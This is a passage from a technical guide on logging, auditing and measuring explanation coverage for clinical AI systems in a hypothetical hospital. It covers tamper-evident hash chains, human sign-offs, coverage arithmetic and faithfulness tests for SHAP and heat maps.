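Noori and colleagues suggest logging full details during pilots and after updates, then switching to random samples or to cases that look risky. They warn that choosing by risk favours cases that someone already considers unusual. Ordinary cases can reveal problems that develop slowly, such as doctors ceasing to question the model.

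Sampling is better suited to scores nobody sees than to high-risk decisions. A family whose relative was outside the sample will get no answer, however well the log represents the average patient. The invented hospital could log every high-risk decision in full and add attributions for a random 1 in 1,000 of the other scores, or about 2,600 a quarter. Neither full logging nor sampling would record what staff ask a chatbot on their own phones.

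### How long to keep the log

To control costs, hospitals can keep short summaries for a long time and delete detailed artifacts sooner. But the explanation is one of the detailed artifacts, so deleting them could defeat the purpose of the log. After a year, the hospital might still have a record that an alert fired with a risk of 0.34, but no record of why.

The hypothetical hospital could keep the rationale for as long as the patient's medical record, usually longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. It could delete the inputs behind scores that nobody saw after two years, except for patients under investigation. It should keep each model version for as long as it keeps any decision that version produced.

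Another way to preserve the rationale is to put it in the clinical record. Simjanoska Misheva, Shahpaski and colleagues, in *AI Act Compliance Within the MyHealth@EU Framework*, propose optional additions to the standard formats that European health systems use to exchange records. These would state whether AI contributed to a document and, if so, the AI's rationale, its risk class and how a person supervised it. The explanation would then travel with a patient who moves to another country. The researchers have only simulated such an exchange. The existing network keeps audit logs for at least 10 years, but these record who sent which document and when, not why a model reached its result.

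### Protecting patients' data

A log of AI decisions is a second store of medical data and needs at least as much protection as the health record. Noori and colleagues recommend encryption, codes in place of names, and access based on a person's job. They also suggest leaving AI outputs in the health record and storing only pointers to them in MedLog, which could keep the log outside the set of records that patients have a right to see under US privacy law. That might protect the hospital more than the patient, who could find it harder to obtain internal artifacts kept outside that set, including the reasons for a decision.

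*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that the size of a log entry can reveal information even when the entry is encrypted, since a large one may contain a scan or long clinical notes. It proposes making every piece of audit evidence the same size, whatever the event. Suppliers worry that large numbers of logged inputs, outputs and reasoning traces could help someone copy their model. A hospital should settle who may see those traces before it signs a contract, or the supplier may refuse to provide them.

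### Making later changes visible

After a patient dies, someone might change a logged risk from 0.34 to 0.24 to make it look as if no alert was due. The usual way to detect such a change is with a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing even one digit of the data produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that recalculates the whole chain and reports the first mismatch.

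The chain doesn't stop an administrator who controls the whole log from changing an entry and recalculating every later hash, or from deleting the most recent entries. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a framework for supervising AI systems that coordinate patient care, therefore proposes that the hospital also regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, keep the log on storage that nobody can overwrite, and give its oversight staff a separate read-only copy. If the hospital sends a hash every night, an administrator can secretly rewrite only the entries added since the last one was sent.

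ClinGuard hashes the patient's data before the AI system makes its proposal. If the laboratory corrects the lactate result the next day, the hash no longer matches, so an investigator can tell that the current data differ from what the system received. The hospital still has to store the original value, because the hash can't restore it.

Old patient data can be deleted without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, deletes the encrypted contents of an old entry but keeps its hash and the outcome of the decision. It also logs the deletion. A hospital using this method should add a random secret to each value before hashing it and delete the secret along with the data. Otherwise, someone could work out a deleted lactate value by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

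None of this makes a log complete or true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar tool, states that the tool protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it. A hospital can check for gaps by comparing the log with a separate source, such as the paging system's list of alerts. A false reason entered at 14:46 will also pass every check, because the chain protects whatever the log contains.

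### Sign-offs and delay

ClinGuard shows how a log could record human approval as well as the AI system's output. A language model proposes an action, and separate software checks it against the hospital's written rules before anything happens. Depending on the risk, the system may only draft the action, carry it out after a person approves, or act alone on simple administrative tasks. To move a patient to a nursing facility, for example, it could send the referral documents automatically if they passed every check, but a person would have to confirm the choice of facility. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

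The decision record lists the evidence, the rules that applied, the options considered, the result of the checks, and the role of each person who must sign. In Wu and colleagues' sample record, the software blocks a referral because a required screening form is missing. One facility is out of the insurer's network, and nobody has confirmed that another can provide the care. The case manager's signature is pending. The record accurately explains why the software blocked the referral, because the software follows fixed rules, but it doesn't explain why the language model proposed the referral.

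Wu and colleagues also measured how much time the checks and logging added. With 1 to 32 simulated users, a typical transaction took 24 to 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. The supervisory steps together took a median of 79 to 111 milliseconds, or under 1% of the total. Writing the log entry took about 9 milliseconds with 32 users, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 0.66 seconds. A risk score runs much faster than a language model, so an added tenth of a second would be a larger share of its running time, but doctors wouldn't notice the delay.

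These were bench tests on one workstation, not in live care. The software approved none of the 674 transactions that Wu and colleagues analysed in detail, partly because the test data lacked required forms. None of those transactions called for a sign-off, so that check was never tested. The results show that the log is fast, but they provide no evidence that basing sign-offs on risk level improves decisions.

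ClinGuard authorises nothing if it can't write to its log. That is sensible for software that places orders or sends patients elsewhere, but dangerous for a deterioration alert, because a full disk could stop a doctor from being warned about a deteriorating patient. Noori and colleagues recommend that logging never delay an alert. The invented hospital should send the alert at once and save the record locally until the main log is available. This carries a small risk of losing a record, which is much less serious than losing an alert.

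### Getting a real reason from the clinician

The clinician's reason is the only part of the rationale that software can't collect automatically. In Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians annotated about a third of the records, even though the alerts went to a study clinician who wasn't treating the patients. Busy ward doctors would probably annotate fewer. The software also classed an alert as "handled" if it prompted any interaction, so that label shows that somebody responded but not what they thought.

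A compulsory "reason for accepting" box would be easy to add, but many doctors would type "noted" or pick the first option. Neither Noori and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared ways to prevent this, so the following suggestions are based on judgement.

The hospital could ask for the reason after the doctor has examined the patient, since a doctor who has just opened the alert doesn't have one yet. The question should be about the patient, such as "What do you think is causing this?", and the form should offer a few choices, including "no deterioration found", and space for a sentence. If the doctor has already written a note, the software could let them select the relevant sentence instead of typing it again. A doctor who responds late should still be able to enter a reason, and the log should show when they entered it.

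Many systems ask for a reason only when a doctor rejects the AI output. This reduces typing but makes agreeing the quickest way to clear the screen, which could encourage the over-reliance that the hospital wants to detect. Accepting and rejecting should take the same effort. The software also shouldn't draft the doctor's reason from the alert, because the log would then repeat the model's explanation instead of recording the doctor's.

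The hospital could read a small random sample of reasons each month and look for identical wording or answers entered within two seconds. It shouldn't set individual doctors a target for filling in the box, because a doctor can meet it by pasting the same sentence every time. Noori and colleagues warn that people may improve the logged figures without improving care.

### What multi-step agents add

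An AI agent may take many steps before it gives advice, such as searching the notes, looking up a guideline, requesting a test and consulting another model. Even the San Diego system, which follows a fixed series of questions, produced a median of 63 MedLog records per patient. MedLog can link these records through a shared run number and show which step led to which. Noori and colleagues say that using MedLog to log agents still needs to be demonstrated.

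An agent's explanation has to cover more than the final answer, because the answer can be right even if an earlier step was dangerous. For example, an agent might order a scan with contrast dye before checking the patient's kidneys and still find the correct diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) proposes auditing each decision for possible harm using only the evidence available at that point, so a later test result can't justify an earlier guess. This requires a log of when each piece of evidence reached the agent.

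*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gives to each option. The agent can choose only from a fixed list of actions, and a clinician can approve, change or reject the order it proposes. A reviewer can then go through a missed diagnosis step by step, as doctors do in a mortality review. The evaluation used past cases, so it couldn't show whether clinicians would use the record or change their decisions because of it.

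If the invented hospital's language model became an agent of this kind, the hospital would need to log each search, including those that found nothing. Suppose the agent recommends a routine referral because it searched only the latest clinic letter and missed an emergency visit the week before. Its stated reasoning might describe the letter accurately without mentioning the visit. A reviewer could find the error only from the list of documents the agent opened.

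## Counting how many decisions have an explanation

A hospital can work out what share of its high-risk decisions have an explanation by counting the explained decisions in its log and dividing by the total number of high-risk decisions. The total has to come from another source, because the log can't show which decisions are missing from it.

Presence coverage is the share of high-risk decisions with any logged rationale. Complete coverage is the share of high-risk decisions with a logged rationale that has valid content in every required field. Neither measures whether the logged reasons are faithful.

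### Finding the total

A hospital that calculates coverage as the share of its log entries that have a rationale will report roughly the same figure even if a fault deletes half the entries at random. A hospital that logged only one decision all year, with a rationale, could report 100% coverage.

Britain's national clinical audits have a similar problem, since a hospital that submits records for only some of its patients can look better than it is. *Clinical Outcomes Publication* (Keenan, Mullan and Cleaver, 2016), a technical manual for these audits, addresses this with case ascertainment, which compares the number of cases in the audit with the number expected from another data source. For example, the *National Asthma and COPD Audit Programme (NACAP)* (Royal College of Physicians, 2021) compares the asthma records that hospitals enter with the discharges in separate national hospital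 statistics.

The outside source needs checking too. NELA's *Case Ascertainment Queries* explains that the emergency laparotomy audit finds its expected cases by applying its inclusion rules to data from each hospital's own coding team, so a miscoded operation could be missing from the total. The national stroke audit sets each team's expected admissions from earlier years' statistics, and SSNAP's *Justification for new HES denominators methodology* describes a change to that method. An AI log should be compared with a total from the same quarter, because use of a new system can double in a year.

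A source is independent enough if a fault that stops the log wouldn't also stop the source. The invented hospital uses a different source for each system.

| System | Source of the total | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alerts | The paging system's list of delivered alerts | One alert sent to three phones may appear three times |
| Chest X-ray reader | The image viewer's list of examinations with an AI result on screen | Radiology orders alone would include X-rays taken while the reader was switched off |
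| Language model | The supplier's itemised bill, grouped by referral | Follow-up questions appear as separate requests |

An insurer could count its decisions using its claims system, which has to record every determination to pay or refuse a claim. Claims data work less well for counting a hospital's decisions. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched US insurance claims for billing codes that identify AI software. They found 14,133 uses between 2018 and 2023 among about 16 million eligible patients, and three-quarters of those uses were for the same heart-scan analysis. They warn that this method may miss AI that runs on a hospital's own systems or through its health records, which is how ward alerts usually reach doctors.

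The hospital should match individual decisions as well as compare totals. If the viewer lists 3,000 examinations and the log has 3,000 entries, 200 of those entries could be duplicates, leaving 200 decisions unlogged. Each decision on the outside list needs its own log entry with the same patient, system and time. The hospital should also investigate log entries with no match, because they may be real decisions missing from the outside list.

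Matching also shows which decisions are missing from the log. If 100 missing alerts are scattered across the quarter, the log still gives a fair picture of the rest, but if they all come from one night when the network failed, the hospital has no recorded reasons for any decision made that night, which was probably one of its riskiest.

Some AI use won't appear on any list. In a survey by the health information company Wolters Kluwer (2026), 40% of healthcare professionals had come across unauthorised AI tools at work and nearly 20% admitted using them. The company sells authorised tools, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but even a much lower rate would matter here. If doctors at the invented hospital had consulted their own chatbots about another 250 emergency referrals, presence coverage for language-model advice would fall from 44% to 35%. The hospital can't add those decisions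 to its total without knowing how many there are, but it can survey staff anonymously and publish the result beside the coverage figure.

### One quarter, three percentages

| System | High-risk decisions | In the log | With a rationale | With a complete rationale | Presence coverage | Complete coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alerts | 6,000 | 5,900 | 5,800 | 5,400 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
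| Chest X-ray reader | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,500 | 1,800 | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Language model | 1,000 | 600 | 440 | 300 | 44.0% | 30.0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,200 | 8,740 | 7,500 | 87.4% | 75.0% |

For the same quarter, the hospital could truthfully tell its board that 95.0% of logged decisions have a rationale (8,740 out of 9,200), that presence coverage is 87.4%, or that complete coverage is 75.0%. If the figure is labelled only "explainability coverage", a reader can't tell which of the three it is. None of them shows that more than half of the language model's decisions have no rationale.

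Complete coverage is the product of three shares, which show where the hospital is losing explanations:

complete coverage = share of decisions in the log × share of those with a rationale × share of those that are complete

For the X-ray reader, this is 90% × 93% × 72% = 60%. Most of the loss comes from incomplete rationales, perhaps because the viewer saves the heat map but doesn't prompt for the clinician's reason. For the language model, it is 60% × 73% × 68% = 30%, and the largest loss comes from advice that never reached the log. A better form would help with the X-rays, but capturing the 400 missing referrals requires a working connection between the language model and the log.

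Keenan and colleagues suggest that a new national audit should quickly capture around 70% of cases and then increase that share in steps to nearly 100%. The language model's 60% is below even that starting point. Audits usually depend on staff entering data about each patient, whereas software can log its own output automatically, so this standard is lenient for the hospital.

### Deciding whether a rationale is complete

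If every field must be filled, the share of complete rationales can be much lower than the completion rate for each field. If each of the eight fields in the hospital's rationale is filled 97% of the time and the gaps fall independently, only 78% (0.97⁸) of rationales will be complete. If the gaps all fall in the same records, 97% will be complete. A report that lists completion only by field would show 97% for every field in both cases, even though 22% of rationales are incomplete in the first.

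The audit manual sets a limit for each of these views. Ideally, a patient's record should be missing less than 5% of its items, and any one item should be missing from less than 10% of patients' records. A rationale has only eight fields, so one missing field is 12.5% of the record, and the 5% limit effectively requires all eight. The 10% limit alone would be far too loose, because if every field just met it and gaps occurred independently, only 43% of rationales would be complete.

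"Valid content" needs a definition for each field. A lactate value needs a unit and a time. The baseline and the 31 contributions to a risk score have to add up to the score. The guideline field may read "none", and the field for missing information may read "nothing missing", but neither may be blank, because a blank could also mean the software failed to write anything.

Software can check all of that, but not whether a sentence explains anything. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 damaged copies of three invented decision records, each with a single defect. A standard format check rejected every copy with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule applied, the scope, the limits and the route for a challenge were all empty. A false record passed every automatic check. Brandes treats correct format, usefulness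 to a reader and truth as separate properties of a record.

In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) tested the same weakness in the logs of AI agents and called it the "container fallacy", the mistake of treating the presence of a log as proof that it can answer questions about a decision. In 75% of the 64 synthetic cases, checks for only a trace or a valid format overstated the evidence. That percentage depends on how Solozobov chose to damage the logs, so it doesn't predict the error rate in a hospital. A check that assessed each piece of evidence separately never overstated what a log could show, but its average accuracy was only 56%.

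The invented hospital uses software to check every rationale and asks clinicians to read a random sample of those that pass. The 7,500 in the table is based on the assumption that the readers found no empty phrases. If one in 25 of the sampled rationales had been empty, the hospital should have lowered its figure for complete coverage from 75% to 72%.

### Published measures of coverage

*Audit-as-code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026) describes a method for scoring whether an AI model is ready for use. Its "coverage and logging" component, the closest published match to presence coverage, scores the percentage of decisions produced with explanations and context. A system scores 0.3 to 0.4 below 50% coverage, 0.5 to 0.6 at about 50%, 0.7 to 0.8 at about 80%, and 0.9 to 1.0 only at 100% with secure logging. The invented hospital's three systems together would score 0.7 to 0.8, while its language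 model alone would score 0.3 to 0.4.

Coverage makes up only 15% of the framework's explainability index. The other 85% covers qualities such as the stability and faithfulness of explanations and how well people understand them. A system with perfect marks on those and a coverage score of 0.3 would have an index of 0.895, well above the 0.75 that the framework requires for its highest risk tier. The framework blocks any system with no audit trail, which should catch the worst cases, but coverage also needs its own minimum because a hospital could otherwise pass with no stored explanation for most of its decisions.

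Muhammad and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on checking only that the required documents exist. In 1,000 synthetic scenarios, this check had a false-pass rate of 41% on safety. Their own method made no errors, but only because they used its verdicts as the correct answers.

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) asks how much evidence each type of system produces without added tools. The analysis uses six groups of evidence: a decision's context, logic, boundary (such as a threshold), signs of quality, any human override, and timing. A group counts as fillable only if the system produces that evidence by design.

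| Type of system | Groups fillable by design | Share | Share if partly fillable groups count as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Machine learning with human review | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Several AI agents that delegate tasks | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

These shares are closer to an estimate of how much extra work a hospital will need to do, and they don't measure how many decisions it has explained. The X-ray reader, for instance, probably belongs in the third row, yet the hospital reached 60% complete coverage by adding heat maps, timestamps and a form for the clinician. Combining a model with rules scores better than using a model alone because the rules leave a readable threshold and a clear record of why a case went to a person. The deterioration alert has some of that advantage, since it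 fires at a fixed risk of 0.25.

The hospital's language model doesn't fit any of the rows, because Solozobov's agent category covers groups of agents that pass work to one another and excludes simpler single-agent systems. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a smaller but more relevant test. It took one worked example for each of six widely used toolkits for building and monitoring AI agents, and checked which parts of a decision an investigator could reconstruct. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the only gap common to all six was the reasoning trace. One person did the classification, and none of the examples came from a live system. They came with Solozobov's own reconstruction software, to demonstrate the formats it can read. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that a standard toolkit will save its language model's reasoning unless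 someone has set it up to do so.

### TRACE and its arithmetic

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, counts decisions whose best available explanation isn't good enough. The case study is a fraud detection system that handles 50,000 financial transactions a day, so its figures don't transfer directly to a hospital. Each explanation gets a quality score:

Q = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × stability

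Confidence is how much of the prediction the eight largest SHAP factors account for. Consistency is how closely SHAP and LIME agree on the ranking of factors. Stability is how similar the explanations for comparable decisions remain from week to week. An explanation with scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80 gets a weighted total of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.79 and passes the threshold of 0.75. If consistency fell to 0.40, the total would be 0.73 and the explanation would fail.

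The "Explainability Debt Score", or EDS, is the share of sampled decisions for which every available method fails:

EDS = (1/N) × Σ 1[max Q < τ]

N is the number of decisions in the sample, max Q is the best score that any method achieves for a decision, and τ is the threshold. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the best score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. A lower EDS is better, and an EDS of 0.23 means 23% of the sampled decisions had no adequate explanation.

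TRACE measures whether someone could produce a good explanation, whereas presence coverage measures whether anyone stored one, so a system could have an EDS of zero and an empty log. A good score also doesn't establish faithfulness, because two methods can agree consistently over time while both misrepresent the model.

The idea of setting a minimum quality is useful, but the reported results don't add up. Pathak reports an EDS of 0.23 on the day of a regulatory audit and attributes 0.18 of it, or 78%, to transactions above $10,000. These made up 12% of all transactions and had an EDS of 0.62. A category's contribution to the total is its share of the volume multiplied by its own score:

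0.12 × 0.62 = 0.07

That is about a third of 0.23. To contribute 0.18, the category would need a score of 1.5, meaning that 150% of its decisions had failed.

The sampling method doesn't explain the difference. Each week Pathak drew 500 decisions, 60% at random from all transactions and 40% from critical cases such as those above $10,000. If all the critical cases were high-value transactions, high-value transactions would make up about 47% of the sample (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.12) and contribute 0.29 (0.47 × 0.62), more than the entire reported score.

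The reported trend has a similar problem. Pathak gives a slope of 0.008 a week and concludes that the audit failure was predictable six months ahead. But the score rose from 0.11 in week 1 to 0.23 in week 52, or about 0.0024 a week. At 0.008 a week it would have reached 0.52. The study also reports a breach in week 52, but 0.23 is below its own limit of 0.25. The formula may still be useful, but these figures don't support the claim that it predicts an audit failure.

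### Weighting a sample correctly

Drawing extra cases from a small but important group, as Pathak did, is good practice. A random sample of 300 from the invented hospital's 10,000 decisions would include only about 30 from the language model, too few to say much about it. But the EDS formula averages the resulting sample as if it were random, which is a mistake.

Suppose the hospital doesn't yet know its complete coverage, and reviewers examine 100 decisions from each system.

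| System | Complete in a sample of 100 | Share of all decisions | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alerts | 90 | 60% | 54 points |
| Chest X-ray reader | 60 | 30% | 18 points |
| Language model | 30 | 10% | 3 points |

The unweighted average is 180 out of 300, or 60%, which would be right for a hospital where each system made a third of the decisions. Weighting each result by the system's actual share of decisions gives 54% + 18% + 3% = 75%, which matches the full count.

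The weights have to come from the independent totals. The log contains only 600 of the 1,000 language-model decisions, so using it would give that system a weight of 6.5% instead of 10% and overstate coverage. The sample has to come from the outside list too, because a reviewer who draws 100 cases from the log will never pick a decision that is missing from it.

### How the figure can mislead

Coverage becomes less reliable once someone's performance is judged by it. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners on how record-keeping for accountability changes organisations. Most who had noticed a change thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues adjusting when they wrote records and what they put in them, classifying events favourably, or falsifying records.

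The invented hospital could improve its figures in several ways without explaining one more decision properly at the time.

| Change | Effect on the reported figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Use the log as the total | Presence rises from 87.4% to 95.0% | Match the log to an outside list, decision by decision |
| Fill the gaps in 1,240 incomplete rationales with stock phrases | Complete coverage rises from 75.0% to 87.4% | Search for repeated text and have a clinician read a sample |
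| Reclassify the language model's advice as low-risk | Presence rises from 87.4% to 92.2% | Report the figure under the old and new rules |
| Add 600 rationales just before the report is due | Presence rises from 87.4% to 93.4% | Compare the time of each rationale with the time of its decision |
| Publish only the overall figure | 87.4% hides the language model's 44.0% | Publish a figure for each system |

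Checking a log for empty fields can't reveal that it conflicts with other records. Social media moderation provides a large-scale example. EU law requires large platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database each time they restrict a post or an account. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' separate transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all for X. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions as fully automated in the database.

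Statements in the same database show how easily required text can become a formality. Brandes used a language model to classify 25 of them, from 25 platforms, and checked the results by hand. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule the platform cited, or 24 on a stricter reading. The sample is tiny, but these were real records that platforms produced under a legal duty to give clear and specific reasons.

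Some repeated text is legitimate. Every deterioration alert should have "none" in the field for the guideline the model used, and many normal X-rays will have nearly the same findings. A search for duplicates should focus on fields that ought to differ between patients, such as the inputs, the main factors and the clinician's reason. If 300 doctors' notes in one quarter read "reviewed, agree with AI", the hospital should count those rationales as incomplete.

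Reclassification is harder to judge because it is sometimes correct. A fall in the number of high-risk decisions is a warning sign if staff are using the systems as much as before. Publishing that number, here 10,000, along with the percentage makes such a fall easy to see.

Coverage should include only rationales logged by a deadline. If the model's reasons reach the log more than a few minutes after its output, someone may have generated them afterwards. A clinician's reason can reasonably wait until the end of the shift. The hospital should keep later rationales, which may be true and useful, but count them separately. Brandes points out that a reader can't distinguish an accurate late record from a rationalisation, and draws on a rule in US administrative law. When a court reviews a government agency's decision, the agency may expand on the reasons it gave at the time but may not supply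 new ones. A hospital could apply the same rule to its records. A doctor who wrote "probable pneumonia" at 14:46 could add the X-ray findings the next day, but a first explanation written after the patient's family has complained shouldn't count towards coverage.

Overall coverage can mislead even when nobody is trying to improve it. The language model makes 10% of the hospital's high-risk decisions but accounts for 44% of those with no rationale (560 of 1,260). If the hospital lowered the alert threshold and the number of alerts doubled to 12,000, overall presence coverage would rise from 87.4% to 90.9% even if every system logged only as well as before. The increase would occur because the alert system, which is the best documented, would make up more of the total. Doctors would have more alerts to answer, and patients referred on the language model's advice would be no more likely to get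 an explanation.

A minimum for each system prevents this better than a target for the average. With a minimum of 80% for presence coverage, the alerts and the X-ray reader would pass and the language model would fail, however many alerts the hospital sent. The hospital should also break down each system's figure by ward, time of day and patient group. The X-ray reader's 83% could mean that about one in six rationales is missing in every department, or that the emergency department logs none at night.

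## Testing whether feature scores and heat maps reflect the model

Testing whether an explanation is faithful is hard because there is usually no independent record of why a complex model gave an output. A hospital could store every weight and calculation step and still not know whether lactate or breathing rate was the main reason for an alert. Researchers therefore test for consequences that should follow if the explanation is right. For example, if a high lactate raised the predicted risk, lowering the lactate value in the input should reduce it. Each test checks only one such consequence, so it can pass a false explanation or fail a true one.

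### What SHAP guarantees

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players here are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline. The score for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The sum runs over every such set. f(S) is the model's average output when it receives the patient's values for the inputs in S and values from reference patients for the rest. In effect, SHAP adds the patient's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when it adds input i. With 31 inputs there are about a billion sets for each input, so general-purpose software uses a sample of them.

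*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Shapley values are the only scores with three properties: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score can't fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

Checking the first property helps catch software faults but gives little evidence of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any method designed to make its scores add up passes this check automatically.

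The scores also depend on the choice of reference patients. Suppose a simple model adds 0.06 to the risk for each mmol/L of lactate. A lactate of 3.8 would score 0.14 against ward patients who average 1.5, but only 0.01 against intensive care patients who average 3.6. Both scores are correct because they compare the patient with different groups. The need to save computing time can also affect the choice. *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (2025) reduced its reference data to 100 representative points for this reason.

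Correlated inputs cause a further problem. Lactate and bicarbonate, another blood result, often move in opposite directions. To score lactate, the software has to run the model with the patient's own bicarbonate and someone else's lactate. If it takes that lactate from any reference patient, it may produce a combination that hardly ever occurs. Taking it from patients with a similar bicarbonate is more realistic, but can give lactate credit for an effect that comes from bicarbonate. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists the assumption that inputs contribute independently among SHAP's limits, and adds that scores can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. In the invented hospital, these are patients whose risk is close to the alert threshold of 0.25.

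### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test ranks the inputs, or regions of an image, by their scores. The tester removes the highest-ranked one, reruns the model, and repeats until none are left. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so the area under a plot of output against inputs removed should be small. The insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the highest-ranked inputs first, so a larger area suggests a more faithful ranking.

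Suppose the hospital replaces the four main inputs to the 71-year-old's alert with typical values, one after another. In SHAP's order (lactate, breathing rate, blood pressure, age), the risk falls from 0.34 to 0.17, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. In the reverse order, it falls to 0.32, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.01. The area under the curve is 0.12 in SHAP's order and 0.21 in reverse, and the faster fall supports SHAP's ranking. A real test should also use many random orders, because the risk will eventually fall whichever inputs are replaced first.

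The main weakness of these tests is that removing inputs can create impossible patient records. If the software replaces removed values with zero, the model may have to assess a patient whose blood pressure and breathing rate are both zero. It wasn't trained on such records, so its output may change because the input is unusual, whether or not blood pressure mattered to the original alert.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a model that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed image regions in four ways and compared heat-map methods with a random order of removal. The best two methods were Grad-CAM, which builds a map from the model's internal image features, and Gradient Attention Rollout, which traces how the model combines parts of the image.

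| How the regions were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with an extreme dark value | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Replaced with an extreme bright value | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Replaced with the darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Left out of the model's calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

These are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better. With patches set to the extreme dark value, the best heat maps barely beat a random order, probably because such patches disrupt the model wherever they are. When the researchers left regions out of the calculation instead, the same maps were clearly better than random. Someone who ran only the first test could have concluded that the heat maps were worthless.

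Testers can leave out regions of an image if the model processes it as separate patches, but a risk score usually needs a value for every input. A hospital could instead take replacement values from real patients who are otherwise similar to the patient being assessed. This makes unrealistic combinations of values less likely, but the replacements may still give clues to the removed value.

The result can also depend on how much data the tester removes. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested explanations of models that predict death from hospital records. For one model, removing the 10% of the data ranked highest by a SHAP variant lowered the output by 0.058. The fall was 0.045 when the ranking came from attention weights, which show how strongly the model links parts of a record. Removing 30% reversed the order, with falls of 0.099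 for the SHAP variant and 0.131 for attention weights.

Fan and colleagues ran a broader comparison on US hospital records, with three prediction tasks and three models for each. Their score combined two measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output falls without the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is how far it falls with only those inputs, so a smaller fall is better.

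| Explanation method | Task and model pairs where it beat random scores |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| Chefer's method (only for models with attention) | 6 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Integrated Gradients also beat SHAP in seven of the nine pairs. It adds up the model's sensitivity to each input as the inputs move from a baseline to the patient's values. LIME may have done poorly partly because each explanation used only 200 samples. LIME and two other methods sometimes failed to beat even random scores, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a well-known method works on its own model.

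Fan and colleagues advise against SHAP and LIME for complex models of this kind, partly because SHAP would take an estimated 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in one task. This objection is weaker for a hospital that explains only its alerts, since 6,000 alerts a quarter would take about 13 hours at the same speed. But each explanation would still take about eight seconds, which is longer than most doctors expect to wait for a risk score.

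### Retraining without the top-ranked inputs

One way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar data is to remove the top-ranked inputs from the training data as well, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops. The new model is then tested on data with the same kind of gaps as its training data. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark of this kind by Hooker and colleagues, in which several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

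Retraining replaces the model being tested with a new one. If someone removes lactate, the new model may learn to use bicarbonate and be just as accurate, even though the original model relied heavily on lactate. The test therefore shows whether the removed inputs held information that the remaining ones lacked. It can help researchers compare explanation methods across a dataset, but it can't show why a particular alert fired.

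### A doubtful score for lactate

Suppose the deterioration model raises an alert for a second patient with the same risk, 0.34, and the same SHAP score for lactate, 0.14. When the hospital reruns the model with a normal lactate, this patient's risk falls only to 0.31, whereas the 71-year-old's fell to 0.17.

This test doesn't establish whether the explanation is faithful. A SHAP score averages the effect of lactate over many combinations of inputs, whereas the rerun changes only lactate. The second patient also has a low bicarbonate. If either result alone is enough to make the model predict a high risk, correcting just one will make little difference.

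The hospital can investigate by also replacing bicarbonate, first alone and then together with lactate. The table shows three patterns it might find.

| Inputs set to normal | Either result is enough | Mostly bicarbonate | Neither matters much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Lactate | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Bicarbonate | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| **Lactate's Shapley value from these runs** | **0.14** | **0.03** | **0.03** |

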